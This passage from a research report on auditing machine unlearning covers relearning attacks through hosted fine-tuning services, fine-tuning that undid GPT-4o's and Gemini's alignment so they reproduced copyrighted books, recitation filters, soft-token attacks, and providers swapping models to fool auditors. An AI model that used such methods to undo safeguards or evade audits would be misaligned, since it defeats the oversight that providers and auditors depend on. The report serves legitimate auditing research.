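K-FADE's scores show how far apart the two kinds of audit could be. Unlearning took the model from 64.3% to 30.1%, a loss of 34.2 points. Suppose an auditor with the weights fine-tunes it back up to 62%. The recovery fraction is (62 − 30.1) / 34.2, or 0.93. Suppose another auditor runs the same job through a service that re-applies the update, and the served model scores 36%. The recovery fraction is now 0.17. (The 62% and 36% are invented for the example.)

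Both auditors are right about what they tested. If the provider keeps the weights and re-applies the update after every job, customers get the model that scores 36%, and the service should pass. If the provider publishes the weights or someone steals them, the new holder can run 200 steps of fine-tuning without re-applying the update. In the earlier inequality, every configuration in *S* now ends with an update that someone with full access to *W* can skip.

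Offering a fine-tuning service is a poor trial before publishing a model's weights unless the provider switches off its safeguards. Otherwise the trial measures the safeguards together with the model, but the provider will publish only the model.

To look for signs that the provider has intervened, an auditor can put the answers to some hazardous test questions in the training file, along with an equal number of invented harmless facts. Ordinary fine-tuning should teach the model both. If it learns the harmless facts but still can't answer the hazardous questions, the provider has probably altered the model after training or is filtering its answers. If it learns neither, the job was probably too short or the learning rate too low. This check also needs an exemption from screening, since the file contains hazardous answers. It would be simpler for the provider to state in writing what it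 does to a model between the end of training and the first query, and for the auditor to include that statement with the result.

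## Recovery experiments run through commercial services

Most relearning experiments use open models because researchers can control every setting. A few teams have instead fine-tuned commercial models through the companies' own services and measured how much hidden text they recovered. Their results are direct evidence on whether this approach can work on a large closed model.

Alignment training had stopped these models from outputting the text. In this stage, a developer teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The researchers applied no unlearning method. Success therefore shows that a service can undo the effects of alignment training, but unlearning may suppress knowledge more deeply.

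*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes one recovery experiment, from a 2025 paper that Cooper co-wrote with Nasr, Rando and others. Aligned chatbots rarely reveal training data under standard extraction methods. Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public API to weaken its alignment, and the tuned model then reproduced pieces of New York Times articles. The team counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens (about 37 words) matched.

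### Recovering books from plot summaries

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tried to recover much longer texts, testing three models on 81 copyrighted books by 47 contemporary authors. They tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through the companies' managed APIs with default settings, and DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, through Tinker. The DeepSeek job used LoRA at rank 32, a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁴ and a batch size of 16.

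The training task resembles the work of a writing assistant for novelists. The researchers cut an author's books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o write a detailed summary about half as long as each excerpt, and trained the model to turn the summaries back into the excerpts. For 30 of the test books, the training data came from other books by the same author and contained between 329 and 5,736 excerpts. For the remaining 51, all by other authors, it came only from Haruki Murakami's novels.

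To test a book, the researchers gave the tuned model a summary of every excerpt and collected 100 outputs for each. By Cooper's estimate, this produces about 100 times as much text as the book itself. A program then scored the outputs:

1. It searched each output for runs of five or more consecutive words that also appear anywhere in the book.
2. It removed any stretch of five or more words that the prompt also contained, and kept what remained of a run only if it still had at least five words.
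3. It pooled the surviving runs from all the outputs and calculated

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{words in the book that at least one surviving run includes}}{\text{all words in the book}}$$

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.36%, and it never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. After fine-tuning, coverage averaged 35% for books when the training data came from the same author and 49% when it came from Murakami. GPT-4o reached 92% on *Coraline* and 86% on *Twilight*, and Gemini reached 85% on *Sapiens*. GPT-4o also produced the longest passage in a single output, 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games*.

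The higher average after training on Murakami probably comes from the choice of test books, which included many bestsellers. Coverage rose with a book's popularity (rank correlation 0.70 with the number of ratings on Goodreads, a book-review site). Hu and colleagues similarly found that facts that appeared often in the training data were the easiest to recover. When Liu and colleagues trained on other randomly chosen authors instead of Murakami, each book's coverage barely changed.

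These results are encouraging for auditors because the researchers didn't search for good settings on either managed API. If Google's published size limit for Gemini 2.5 Pro adapters applied to this job, a small adapter was enough to extract long passages from a frontier model. The three models had also memorized largely the same books (correlations of at least 0.90), even though one ran on a low-level API with a known adapter and the other two on managed APIs that disclose much less.

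OpenAI no longer lists GPT-4o among the models available for fine-tuning, so outsiders can't repeat that part of the experiment. Liu and colleagues haven't released their tuned weights, training sets or extracted text.

### How much of the coverage is memory

Cooper argues that the coverage figures are not valid evidence of memorization. Researchers normally require a match of about 37 words, because shorter matches can happen by chance. In one of Cooper's invented examples, the phrase "two cups on the table" appears both in a book and in a model's story about a kitchen.

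The summaries are another problem because they give the model a scene's characters and events in order. If a summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a walk to the marsh, a capable model could write eight words that match the book without having memorized them. The program's second step removes only unbroken copies of the prompt, so it would not catch these matches. Cooper accepts that the long passages in single outputs do reproduce the books.

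Cooper also says that the paper doesn't show how long the matches were. It now includes a breakdown, which partly supports the criticism:

| Length of matching run | Share of covered words, training on Murakami | Share of covered words, training on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

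After training on Murakami, average coverage was 48.5%, and 5.6% of the covered words were in runs of 50 words or more, so those runs made up only about 2.7% of the average book. The share was far larger for a few famous books. In GPT-4o's outputs, such runs covered 69% of *Coraline* and 44% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*.

The paper also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. Two unrelated books gave a score of 0.9%. A tuned model's outputs for one book averaged 11.1% when scored against an unrelated book. That is higher than GPT-4o's 7.36% before tuning, which suggests that training on novels raises the score a little even when there is no memorized text to find. A fair comparison should therefore use a baseline of about 11%.

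Even 11% may be too low. The model wrote those outputs from summaries of a different book, so hints in the prompt could not raise the coverage. Cooper would prefer to run the whole procedure on a book published after the model's training ended. The model cannot have memorized such a book, so any coverage would come from chance and from the summaries.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the summaries by measuring how much each one overlapped with its excerpt. Across 73,170 pairs of excerpts and models, none of their four overlap measures correlated above 0.09 with the length of the longest match. The summaries are therefore unlikely to explain the long passages. The result is weaker evidence about the five-word matches, which make up most of the coverage, because the test considered only the longest match for each excerpt.

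An auditor checking whether a model still holds a text should report long passages separately from total coverage and compare the outputs with the whole of the removed text. Of GPT-4o's passages longer than 20 words, 40% came from a different part of the book than the excerpt in the prompt, as did 21% of Gemini's and 14% of DeepSeek's. A scoring program that looked only for that excerpt would have missed all of these.

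Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs for all 81 books cost between $11,500 and $14,400, or roughly $140 to $180 per book, while the fine-tuning cost about $300. Cooper cites the cost as a reason to doubt that anyone would use this method to avoid buying a novel, but an auditor with a few books to check could afford it. A relearning audit with a few hundred short questions would cost far less.

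### The choice of training data

Liu and colleagues repeated the attack on *The Handmaid's Tale* with different training data. One set came from Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright. Another contained 5,736 machine-written stories credited to an invented author, the same number of examples as in the Murakami set. Training on Woolf worked about as well as training on Murakami, but training on the machine-written stories worked much less well. The table gives coverage and, in brackets, the longest passage in a single output.

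| Training data | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% (18 words) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Machine-written stories | 19.4% (18 words) | 28.2% (64 words) | 20.3% (90 words) |
| Murakami's novels | 72.3% (425 words) | 70.8% (326 words) | 50.6% (244 words) |

The researchers conclude that the fine-tuning text has to overlap with the model's pretraining data, and they call the extraction after fine-tuning on machine-written stories minimal. Cooper objects that a score of 19.4% cannot be treated as almost nothing in a control if it counts as evidence of memorization elsewhere. Cooper also suggests that fine-tuning on real literary prose may make a model write sentences more like those in real books, which would raise its coverage even if it had not memorized the book.

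Better style could explain some of the five-word matches, but not 425 consecutive words. Both attacks used the same service and the same number of examples, so the longest passages suggest that the kind of training text determined how much memorized text the attack on GPT-4o recovered. An auditor who had chosen the machine-written stories would have found no passage longer than the untuned model's 18 words and might have concluded that GPT-4o had not memorized the novel.

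Fine-tuning can also make memorized text harder to extract. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) tested open models trained on computer code. After three epochs of fine-tuning, the models no longer reproduced about 30% of the samples previously extracted from them. The loss was greatest for the software licence notices at the top of many files. The smallest model, StarCoder2-3B, had memorized 69% of the licences in the test before fine-tuning and 6% afterward. An unsuitable training set can therefore erase the evidence an auditor is looking for, so an audit should include several different training sets.

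Some attacks don't need real text. In *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), the attacker wants private facts about people that a model once gave readily but gives less often after later training on other material. The attacker builds the training set from questions and answers that the model itself generates, and doesn't need to know whose records the model holds. A provider that screened this training set would find little reason to reject it, although some of the generated answers might happen to be true. The attack also requires token probabilities, so it works only on services that report them.

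### Comparison with the original model

Outsiders can't calculate a recovery fraction for GPT-4o or Gemini because the companies do not release the versions from before alignment training. Meta published both versions of Llama-3.1-405B, its largest Llama 3 model, and Liu and colleagues measured the same books on each.

| Version of Llama-3.1-405B | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Before instruction training | Up to 92.0% |
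| After instruction training | 10.5–24.5% |
| After fine-tuning on Murakami's novels | 49.7–80.3% |

The ranges cover several books, so they only bound the recovery fraction for the book with 92.0% coverage. The fraction would be (49.7 − 24.5) / (92.0 − 24.5), or 0.37, if that book was at the least favourable end of both later ranges, and (80.3 − 10.5) / (92.0 − 10.5), or 0.86, if it was at the most favourable end of both. Fine-tuning therefore recovered a large part of the hidden text, but it left at least a seventh of that book's lost coverage unrecovered.

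An auditor using this method would have underestimated how much the model held. If the same is true of GPT-4o, its weights may hold more of these books than the published coverage suggests.

The paper lists training settings for the other three models but not for Llama, so it is unclear whether this job ran on a hosted service. The result therefore measures how much this training recipe understates memory, but not necessarily how much a hosted service does.

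Liu and colleagues tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 only through Tinker, but anyone with enough computing power can download its weights and fine-tune it directly. They could have measured the service's effect by running the same attack on the downloaded weights, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and comparing the results. The experiment would show how far the best result in *S*, the configurations a service accepts, falls short of the best in *W*, those open to a weight holder, on a model much larger than the ones in most relearning studies.

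It's uncertain how well these results would carry over to an unlearned model. Instruction training teaches a model how to behave in conversation and isn't normally aimed at any particular book, whereas unlearning trains directly against the text to be removed. Hu and colleagues found that longer unlearning made book titles harder to recover, so a service that brings out most of *Coraline* from GPT-4o might recover much less from a model trained for many steps to unlearn the book.

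Relearning experiments on smaller open models give some reason to expect that relearning would still work through a hosted fine-tuning service, and the results for GPT-4o and Gemini add evidence that these services can train large closed models effectively. To test this directly, a provider would have to apply a known unlearning method to a commercial model and let outsiders attack it through its service.

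### Filters on the answers

Gemini's scores are hard to interpret because Google filters the model's outputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty answer with a stop code, "RECITATION", that named the book and the location of the matching text. Liu and colleagues saw this for at least ten titles, including *Sapiens*, *The Kite Runner* and *A Game of Thrones*. They attribute some of Gemini's lower scores to the filter.

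The table compares coverage for five of those books, with the longest passage in a single output in brackets.

| Book | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hunger Games* | 79% (467 words) | 67% (76 words) | 57% (305 words) |
| *The Kite Runner* | 74% (165 words) | 62% (51 words) | 59% (194 words) |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 69% (444 words) | 61% (109 words) | 72% (452 words) |
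| *The Da Vinci Code* | 57% (201 words) | 48% (59 words) | 58% (268 words) |
| *Sapiens* | 68% (327 words) | 85% (445 words) | 74% (393 words) |

On the first four books, Gemini's longest passages are much shorter than those of the other two models, while its coverage is only moderately lower and sometimes higher than DeepSeek's. A filter that stops long copying would produce this pattern, because short matches would still get through. But the models differ in other ways, and on *Sapiens* Gemini has both the highest coverage and the longest passage despite the filter. These figures are therefore not enough to determine how much Gemini would have reproduced without the filter.

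An auditor using Google's service can record every blocked answer, because the service reports why each response stopped. How the auditor scores those answers can greatly change the result. Suppose a model scores 65% on 157 questions before unlearning and 30% afterwards. After fine-tuning, the service blocks 40 of its answers, and 60 of the remaining 117 are correct. The model then scores 38% if blocked answers count as wrong, but 51% if they are excluded.

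| Treatment of the 40 blocked answers | Score | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 38% | 0.23 |
| Leave them out | 51% | 0.61 |
| Count them as correct | 64% | 0.96 |

The model would nearly pass the audit under the first treatment and fail it under the third. Leaving out the blocked answers also biases the result, because a filter is more likely to block answers that contain the forbidden material.

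A blocked answer is sometimes useful evidence. When Google's filter cites a book and a location, the model has probably begun to reproduce that book, so the auditor could reasonably count the answer as a partial recovery. A filter for hazardous biology would probably block answers for their subject rather than their accuracy, so a blocked answer about a virus would show only that the model tried to answer. If the provider won't exempt the auditor from the filter, it could supply the blocked text instead.

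### Early evidence on teaching models new facts

Results from commercial services have not always been so favourable. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested how well these services could teach a model new facts, tuning GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash through Google.

The facts were of four kinds: recent news, details about invented people, changes to medical guidelines, and renamed functions in a programming library. The researchers gave each model 50 to 150 facts as questions and answers. They trained on the news and the invented people for up to 30 epochs with a batch size of one, or up to 1,500 steps for the 50 news questions and 4,500 for the 150 questions about people. They then asked the models the training questions and reworded versions of them. The table shows each model's best score across training lengths.

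| Model | News, trained questions | News, reworded | Invented people, trained questions | Invented people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 98% | 100% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 66% | 99% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 56% | 91% | 19% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6% | 0% | 5% | 1% |

Wu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 37% when a model has to apply a new fact beyond the exact training question. This figure averages all five models' scores on reworded questions. It is much lower than the roughly 60% average for OpenAI's three models because the two Gemini models hardly learned even the training questions. Scores were lower when the training contradicted something the model already knew. On coding questions that used the renamed functions, the OpenAI models averaged 10%.

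These low scores are weaker evidence against auditing through hosted fine-tuning than they first appear. Wu and colleagues tested whether a model could use a fact it had just learned, whereas a relearning audit looks for facts already in the weights. GPT-4o correctly answered only 19% of the reworded questions about invented people, but it reproduced hundreds of consecutive words from novels after Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it through the same company's service.

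Poor generalization can even help an auditor. In *FineTuneBench*, models could rarely use new facts to answer questions that weren't in the training file. For example, after learning how much two invented people weighed, they were little better than before at saying which person was heavier. So if an audited model starts answering held-out questions after similar training, it probably didn't learn the answers from the training file.

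The gap between the trained and reworded questions suggests that an audit's held-out questions should have the same form as its training questions. An auditor who trains on short questions and tests with long clinical cases may miss knowledge that has come back. The models also repeated trained answers where they didn't belong. One learned the temperature at a baseball game on 8 September 2024 and gave the same temperature for a game on 8 September 2030. A model in a relearning audit could similarly answer a held-out question with a fact from the training file, which would hide some of the recovery.

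### Why Gemini 1.5 failed and Gemini 2.5 did not

The Gemini 1.5 results are a more serious problem for audits that rely on hosted fine-tuning. Neither model learned more than 6% of the news or the details about people in its training file, and more epochs did not help. Most answers about the invented people still denied that they existed, even though Wu and colleagues had made sure the safety filters were off. They suspect that Google's tuning was too weak to overcome the refusals the models had learned in instruction training.

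A relearning audit has to overcome this sort of learned behaviour. If a service couldn't teach a model the contents of the training file, an audit run there would probably have recovered little, even from a model that held all the suppressed knowledge.

Wu and colleagues used the default learning rate and, on Google's service, the default adapter size. They tried other learning rates and batch sizes only in small experiments and saw no improvement. Using the defaults was a sensible way to measure what an ordinary developer would get, but an auditor wants to know the most the service can do. The Gemini 1.5 models might have learned the facts with a larger adapter or a higher learning-rate multiplier, so their failure doesn't establish the limit of Google's service.

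However, default settings make a success more convincing. Liu and colleagues also used the defaults on OpenAI's and Google's services, and trying other settings as well could not have lowered the most they recovered.

Their success with Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that Google's service can now do far more than *FineTuneBench* suggested, at least for some tasks. The cause of the difference is unclear. The model was newer, and Google may have changed its training program. The training files were also much larger, with hundreds or thousands of excerpts, compared with the 50 to 150 facts that Wu and colleagues used. The model also had to recall text already in its weights rather than learn something new.

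Anyone with access to Google's service could narrow this down by training a Gemini 2.5 model on the *FineTuneBench* questions. If the model learned them, the improvement would come from the model or the service. If it failed as Gemini 1.5 did, the service would probably be better at bringing back old knowledge than at teaching new facts. It could then still support an audit for residual knowledge, but not one that has to teach a model a subject filtered out of its training data.

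## What a result obtained through a service can prove

If a fine-tuning job on a service brings back facts that the training file didn't contain, the weights almost certainly held those facts. If it doesn't, either unlearning removed the knowledge or the test was too weak to find it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, four recovery methods failed on a model before relearning restored nearly all its accuracy. From those four results alone, an examiner could not have distinguished the model from one that lacked the knowledge.

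Stronger tests have the same limit. Deeb and Roger say their attack could miss knowledge if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, because exposing some facts would not expose the others.

### The chance that knowledge remains after a failed test

Let *s* be the test's sensitivity, the probability that it recovers knowledge from a model that still holds it. Suppose that the auditor starts with even odds and that the test never reports a recovery from a model without the knowledge. Out of 200 such models, 100 hold the knowledge and 100 don't. With *s* = 0.9, the test misses 10 of the first group and correctly finds nothing in the 100 others. The chance that a model still holds the knowledge after a failed recovery is therefore 10/110, or about 9%. With *s* = 0.3, the test misses 70 models, and the chance is 70/170, or about 41%. In general,

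$$P(\text{knowledge remains} \mid \text{no recovery}) = \frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

A negative result from a test with a sensitivity of 0.3 barely changes the auditor's opinion, lowering a starting probability of 50% to about 41%. For a starting probability *p* and a sensitivity *s*, the probability after a negative result is (1 − *s*)*p* / [(1 − *s*)*p* + 1 − *p*].

| Chance that knowledge remains, before the audit | After a failed recovery, *s* = 0.9 | *s* = 0.6 | *s* = 0.3 |
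|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 29% | 41% |
| 80% | 29% | 62% | 74% |
| 90% | 47% | 78% | 86% |

A 50% starting probability that the knowledge is still recoverable is generous to a developer who used an ordinary unlearning method, since most of these methods have left recoverable knowledge behind. If we start from 90%, even a very good test that finds nothing leaves the question nearly open. The starting probability should be lower for a developer who filtered the training data.

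Repeating the audit helps only if the repeats can fail for different reasons. Three independent audits with *s* = 0.3 would cut the chance from 50% to about 26%. But if all three fail because the service's adapter is too small, the second and third provide no further evidence.

Nobody knows *s* for the current commercial services. The recovery of whole passages from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that *s* is well above zero for famous books, while the *FineTuneBench* results suggest it was very low for Gemini 1.5. Neither experiment used an unlearned model.

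A badly designed test can have a sensitivity of zero without anyone noticing. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, made 820 unlearned versions of small open models that had learned invented facts. They screened each version by comparing how improbable it found the forgotten facts with how improbable it found similar facts it had never learned. With four facts of each kind, there are 70 ways to divide the eight results between the two groups, so even the most extreme result has a 1-in-70 probability of arising by chance. The screen examined up to 20 models together and flagged a model only if that probability was at most 1 in 400. It therefore could not flag any model, however much the model remembered, and it flagged none of the 820. With 16 comparison facts, there were 4,845 ways to divide the results, and the same screen flagged 498 models.

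Even among the 322 models that passed the stronger screen, only 28% were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts.

### When the subset argument fails

Someone with the weights could also run a customer's fine-tuning job, so recovery through a service should be a lower bound on what an attacker with the weights could achieve. This assumes that the attacker has the same model and the provider's resources.

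A provider can train models that are too large for most attackers to fine-tune. Recovery on such a model still shows that the knowledge is in the weights, but a thief with a few computers might not be able to extract it. This probably matters in few cases, because LoRA needs only slightly more hardware than running the model, so anyone who can't afford to fine-tune a stolen model probably can't afford to run it either. Attacking a small model takes little compute. The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly six seconds per step. At that rate, the few hundred steps of an ordinary relearning attack would take less than an hour.

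The service may also add something that the weights lack. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer hazardous questions when the prompt included a relevant passage, so a tuned model with a search tool could produce correct answers from the web. An auditor should switch such tools off and ask the provider to confirm that they are off. The provider might also mix its original training data into every job to protect the model's general abilities. Siddiqui and colleagues found that retraining on the original data revived forgotten pictures better than retraining on new data, so a thief who had the weights but not that data might recover less than the service's customer.

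If an audit recovers knowledge through a service despite changes that hide it, such as re-applying the unlearning update, the weights hold at least that much, so the result is still a valid lower bound. But under such changes, a failure to recover knowledge is very little evidence about what the weights hold.

The auditor also has to trust that the service trained the right model. By mistake or on purpose, the provider could tune an older version, or one unlearned more thoroughly than the version it plans to publish. Outputs alone may not reveal this. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a developer who answers some queries with the model's response to a different input. When the auditor's detector saw only the model's final predictions, it did no better than guessing, no matter how large it was or how many queries it had. This test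 used small classifiers with yes-or-no outputs, and a language model's long answers would probably contain more evidence of a swap.

If the provider later publishes the weights, anyone can rerun the audit and compare the results. If the model stays closed, the auditor depends on the provider's records. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that tests on a model may never settle whether unlearning worked, and that auditors may have to rely on verified records of how the unlearning was done.

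### False alarms

The calculation above assumed that the test never finds knowledge the model lacks. But a strong enough test can teach the model the knowledge it is meant to detect, and Chen and colleagues give the clearest example.

A language model converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft token is a list of numbers that corresponds to no real word. An attacker adds soft tokens to the end of a question and adjusts their numbers until the model gives a chosen answer. Some researchers had used this attack to show that unlearning fails. They reasoned that a model that has really lost a fact should need more soft tokens to produce it.

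Chen and colleagues tested this on the TOFU benchmark's facts about fictitious authors, using two open chat models and seven unlearning methods. They allowed up to 3,000 adjustments and doubled the number of soft tokens whenever an attempt failed. The table gives the average number of soft tokens needed.

| Model's history | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the facts | 3.07 | 3.11 |
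| Trained on the facts | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then unlearned (range over seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

The attack extracted the "forgotten" answers just as easily from models that had never been trained on them, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues then used it to produce random strings, which no model could have memorized. One soft token was enough to produce 150 random characters, and ten were enough for more than 400.

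An auditor using this attack would conclude that every model in the table still holds the facts. The attacker must know the answer in advance, and adjusting the soft tokens writes the answer into them. A customer of a managed API can't run the attack, because it requires access to the model's internal calculations. So weight access can raise an audit's false alarm rate as well as its sensitivity, and an auditor who has it needs stricter controls.

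Fine-tuning could do the same on a much larger scale. A soft token in these models has 4,096 numbers, while a rank-16 adapter on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of Llama-3-8B has about 42 million. Relearning audits try to avoid the problem by testing facts that the training file doesn't contain, but this doesn't always work. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, although it could not have known the answers. Apparently the questions share patterns, so learning from some of them helps a model answer the rest.

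WMDP-Bio has a similar weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Suppose unlearning lowers a model's score from 65% to 30%, and fine-tuning on similar questions teaches it only to choose the longest answer. It would then score 46%, a recovery fraction of (46 − 30) / (65 − 30), or 0.46, without recovering any of the unlearned knowledge. To address this, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868 questions.

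O'Brien and colleagues saw another false alarm when they trained models on biology documents that a language model had rewritten to be wrong. They hoped this would suppress hazardous knowledge further, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions often rose. False documents can't teach true facts, and they suspect that training on biology-related text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test.

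False alarms matter most when the knowledge is unlikely to be there. Suppose a test with *s* = 0.3 also reports a recovery from 10% of clean models. If the knowledge is as likely to be present as absent, a reported recovery is correct 75% of the time (0.3 / 0.4). If the chance that it is present is only 10%, as it might be for a well-filtered model, that falls to 25%.

### Separating recovery from teaching

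A relearning audit needs a negative control, which is a model that never had the knowledge and undergoes the same attack. Only the gain beyond that model's gain counts as recovery. Deeb and Roger explain that a raw measure, such as the number of steps needed for relearning, isn't enough because without a baseline nobody can tell whether the model had hidden the fact or lost it.

*UNO (2025)* shows how much the baseline can change the result. It applied a relearning attack with 20 examples and 50 training steps to image generators that had unlearned one class of picture, and to generators retrained without that class. After the attack, every unlearned generator produced fewer pictures of the forgotten class than the retrained one on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but more on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. Only the CelebA result suggests that the unlearned generators retained information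 about the forgotten class.

For a large closed model, a retrained version without the forget set rarely exists, so an auditor can instead use facts the model could not have learned in training as the control. These can be events from after its training ended, or invented facts with the same form as the real ones and arbitrarily chosen right answers, as Yang and Yeung used. The auditor then tests the tuned model on both the real and the control questions. If its score on invented questions rises from 25% to 31%, about six points of the rise on the real questions may come from better test-taking. This method needs nothing from the provider, though invented questions may not have the same shortcuts as a published test.

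Feng and colleagues instead recommend limiting how much information the attack can inject and reporting that limit. In their example, an automated search looks for a prompt that makes an unlearned model answer WMDP-Bio questions. The 100-token prompt can encode about 1,500 bits, and giving the right option for 55% of the roughly 1,300 questions takes about 1,430, so the prompt could in theory contain those answers. The limit is less useful for fine-tuning, because the answers to 157 four-option questions need only 314 bits and any realistic training file can hold far more. The file's size can't rule out that fine-tuning taught the model the answers, so the auditor has to rely on independent facts and a control.

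### Measuring a test's sensitivity

A positive control is a model known to hold the suppressed knowledge. If the auditor's procedure can't recover the knowledge from that model, its failure on the audited model is not evidence that the knowledge is absent.

Deeb and Roger built a model known to retain information after unlearning. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then froze that half and trained the second half to unlearn the birthdays, so the information had to survive in the frozen layers. Unlearning cut accuracy to 35%, and their attack brought it back to 83%, a recovery fraction of 0.76. A provider could do the same with its closed model, put the result on its fine-tuning service and let the auditor attack it.

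The control should run on the same service as the audit, with the same settings, data limits and filters. Ideally, the provider wouldn't tell the auditor which of several models is the control, because an auditor who knows that a model holds the knowledge may search harder.

A single control is weak evidence of the procedure's sensitivity. If the procedure succeeds on all *n* controls, the lowest sensitivity consistent with that result at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/*n*). The last column gives the chance that knowledge remains after an audit with that sensitivity fails to recover it, starting from even odds.

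| Controls, all successful | Sensitivity at least | Knowledge remains, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 49% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 21% |
| 20 | 0.86 | 12% |

These figures depend on the strong assumption that the controls hide knowledge in the same way as the audited model. Yang and Yeung's screen identified all 45 models that had learned the invented facts and never unlearned them, with one false alarm on 45 clean models. When the researchers disguised the knowledge with what they call entity-routing suppression, the screen identified 35 of 45, a sensitivity of 0.78. An auditor who had calibrated the screen on the easier cases would have been too confident in its results.

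An auditor without the provider's help could try to create a control. One fine-tuning job would teach the model invented facts, another would train it to deny them, and a third would try to relearn them. But facts learned in fine-tuning seem to behave differently from facts learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger's attack recovered most of the original accuracy on pretrained facts, but less than 35% on birthdays taught through fine-tuning after two of the three unlearning methods. A successful control is therefore more useful than a failed one, which doesn't show that the service is weak because unlearning may have destroyed the facts.

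O'Brien and colleagues have published a better set of models for this purpose. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models include one trained on all the data, versions treated with a suppression method called circuit breaking, and others trained on data with most of the hazardous biology filtered out. The circuit-broken models serve as positive controls and the filtered ones as negative controls. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, as expected in a working test. The models share the architecture of the Pythia family, which Google's service for open models doesn't list, so an auditor would need a service that accepts them or would have to imitate a service's limits on other machines.

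### Comparing a restricted attack with an unrestricted one

Positive controls on a service measure how often the test works. To measure how much it misses, the auditor can take open models unlearned by the same method as the closed one and attack each of them twice, once using only the settings the service allows and once without restrictions. The difference in recovery fraction is what the test misses because of the service's limits. The weakened attack in *TamperBench* shows that this difference can be very large.

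The shortfall may also be zero, or it may appear negative because a real search tries only a few attacks and the restricted search may happen to find a better one. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that LoRA recovered forgotten content faster than full fine-tuning.

Suppose that on the open models the unrestricted attack recovers 0.90 of the lost knowledge on average and the restricted one 0.60. If the service recovers 0.40 from the closed model, the auditor could scale that up by 0.90/0.60 and estimate 0.60. Scaling doesn't help in the most important case, where the service recovers nothing, because the estimate is then zero too. It is safer to treat the 0.30 gap as a margin and report in that case that the closed model may hold up to about 0.30 of the lost knowledge, or more if the gap varied a lot between the open models.

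The measured shortfall carries over to a closed model only if several conditions hold:

- The developer used the same unlearning method at a similar strength, and says so.
- The knowledge is of the same kind, since planted facts, common facts and rare facts come back at different rates.
- The imitation matches the real service, including the adapter, the loss and anything the provider does after training.
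- The shortfall is stable across open models of different sizes and families, so there is some reason to expect the same in a larger one.

The developer's method of suppressing knowledge can greatly change how much data relearning takes. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining by periodically training the model in reverse on medical text. A one-billion-parameter model treated this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one treated with filtering alone. An auditor could infer little about such a model from a shortfall measured on models unlearned after pretraining.

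The benefit of fuller access can also differ between similar models for no obvious reason. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to spot lies by four open language models. Detectors that saw only the reply text scored 0.78 on Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model and 0.91 on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Full access to internal activations added 0.21 for Mistral but 0.08 for Gemma. They warn that an access requirement calibrated on one model may be wrong for another.

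### Trading access for data and compute

Goyal and colleagues' main proposal is to consider how much access an auditor needs together with how much data and computing power. They vary all three on a grid, measure how well an audit works at each point, and connect the points where it works equally well. If an audit with more access and less data works as well as one with less access and more data, the auditor can trade one for the other.

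They tried this on three tasks:

- **Fairness.** The auditor estimates how differently a small classifier treats two groups. More queries and a larger detector reduced the error by up to 0.10, while more access reduced it by 0.03 at most.
- **Manipulation.** The auditor checks whether the developer reported the model's real response. Access was decisive, and extra data didn't help an auditor who saw only the final prediction.
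- **Lie detection.** Without access to the model's activations, a detector trained on 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90. With one layer of activations, 100 transcripts were enough for 0.92, and 3,000 raised the score to 0.98.

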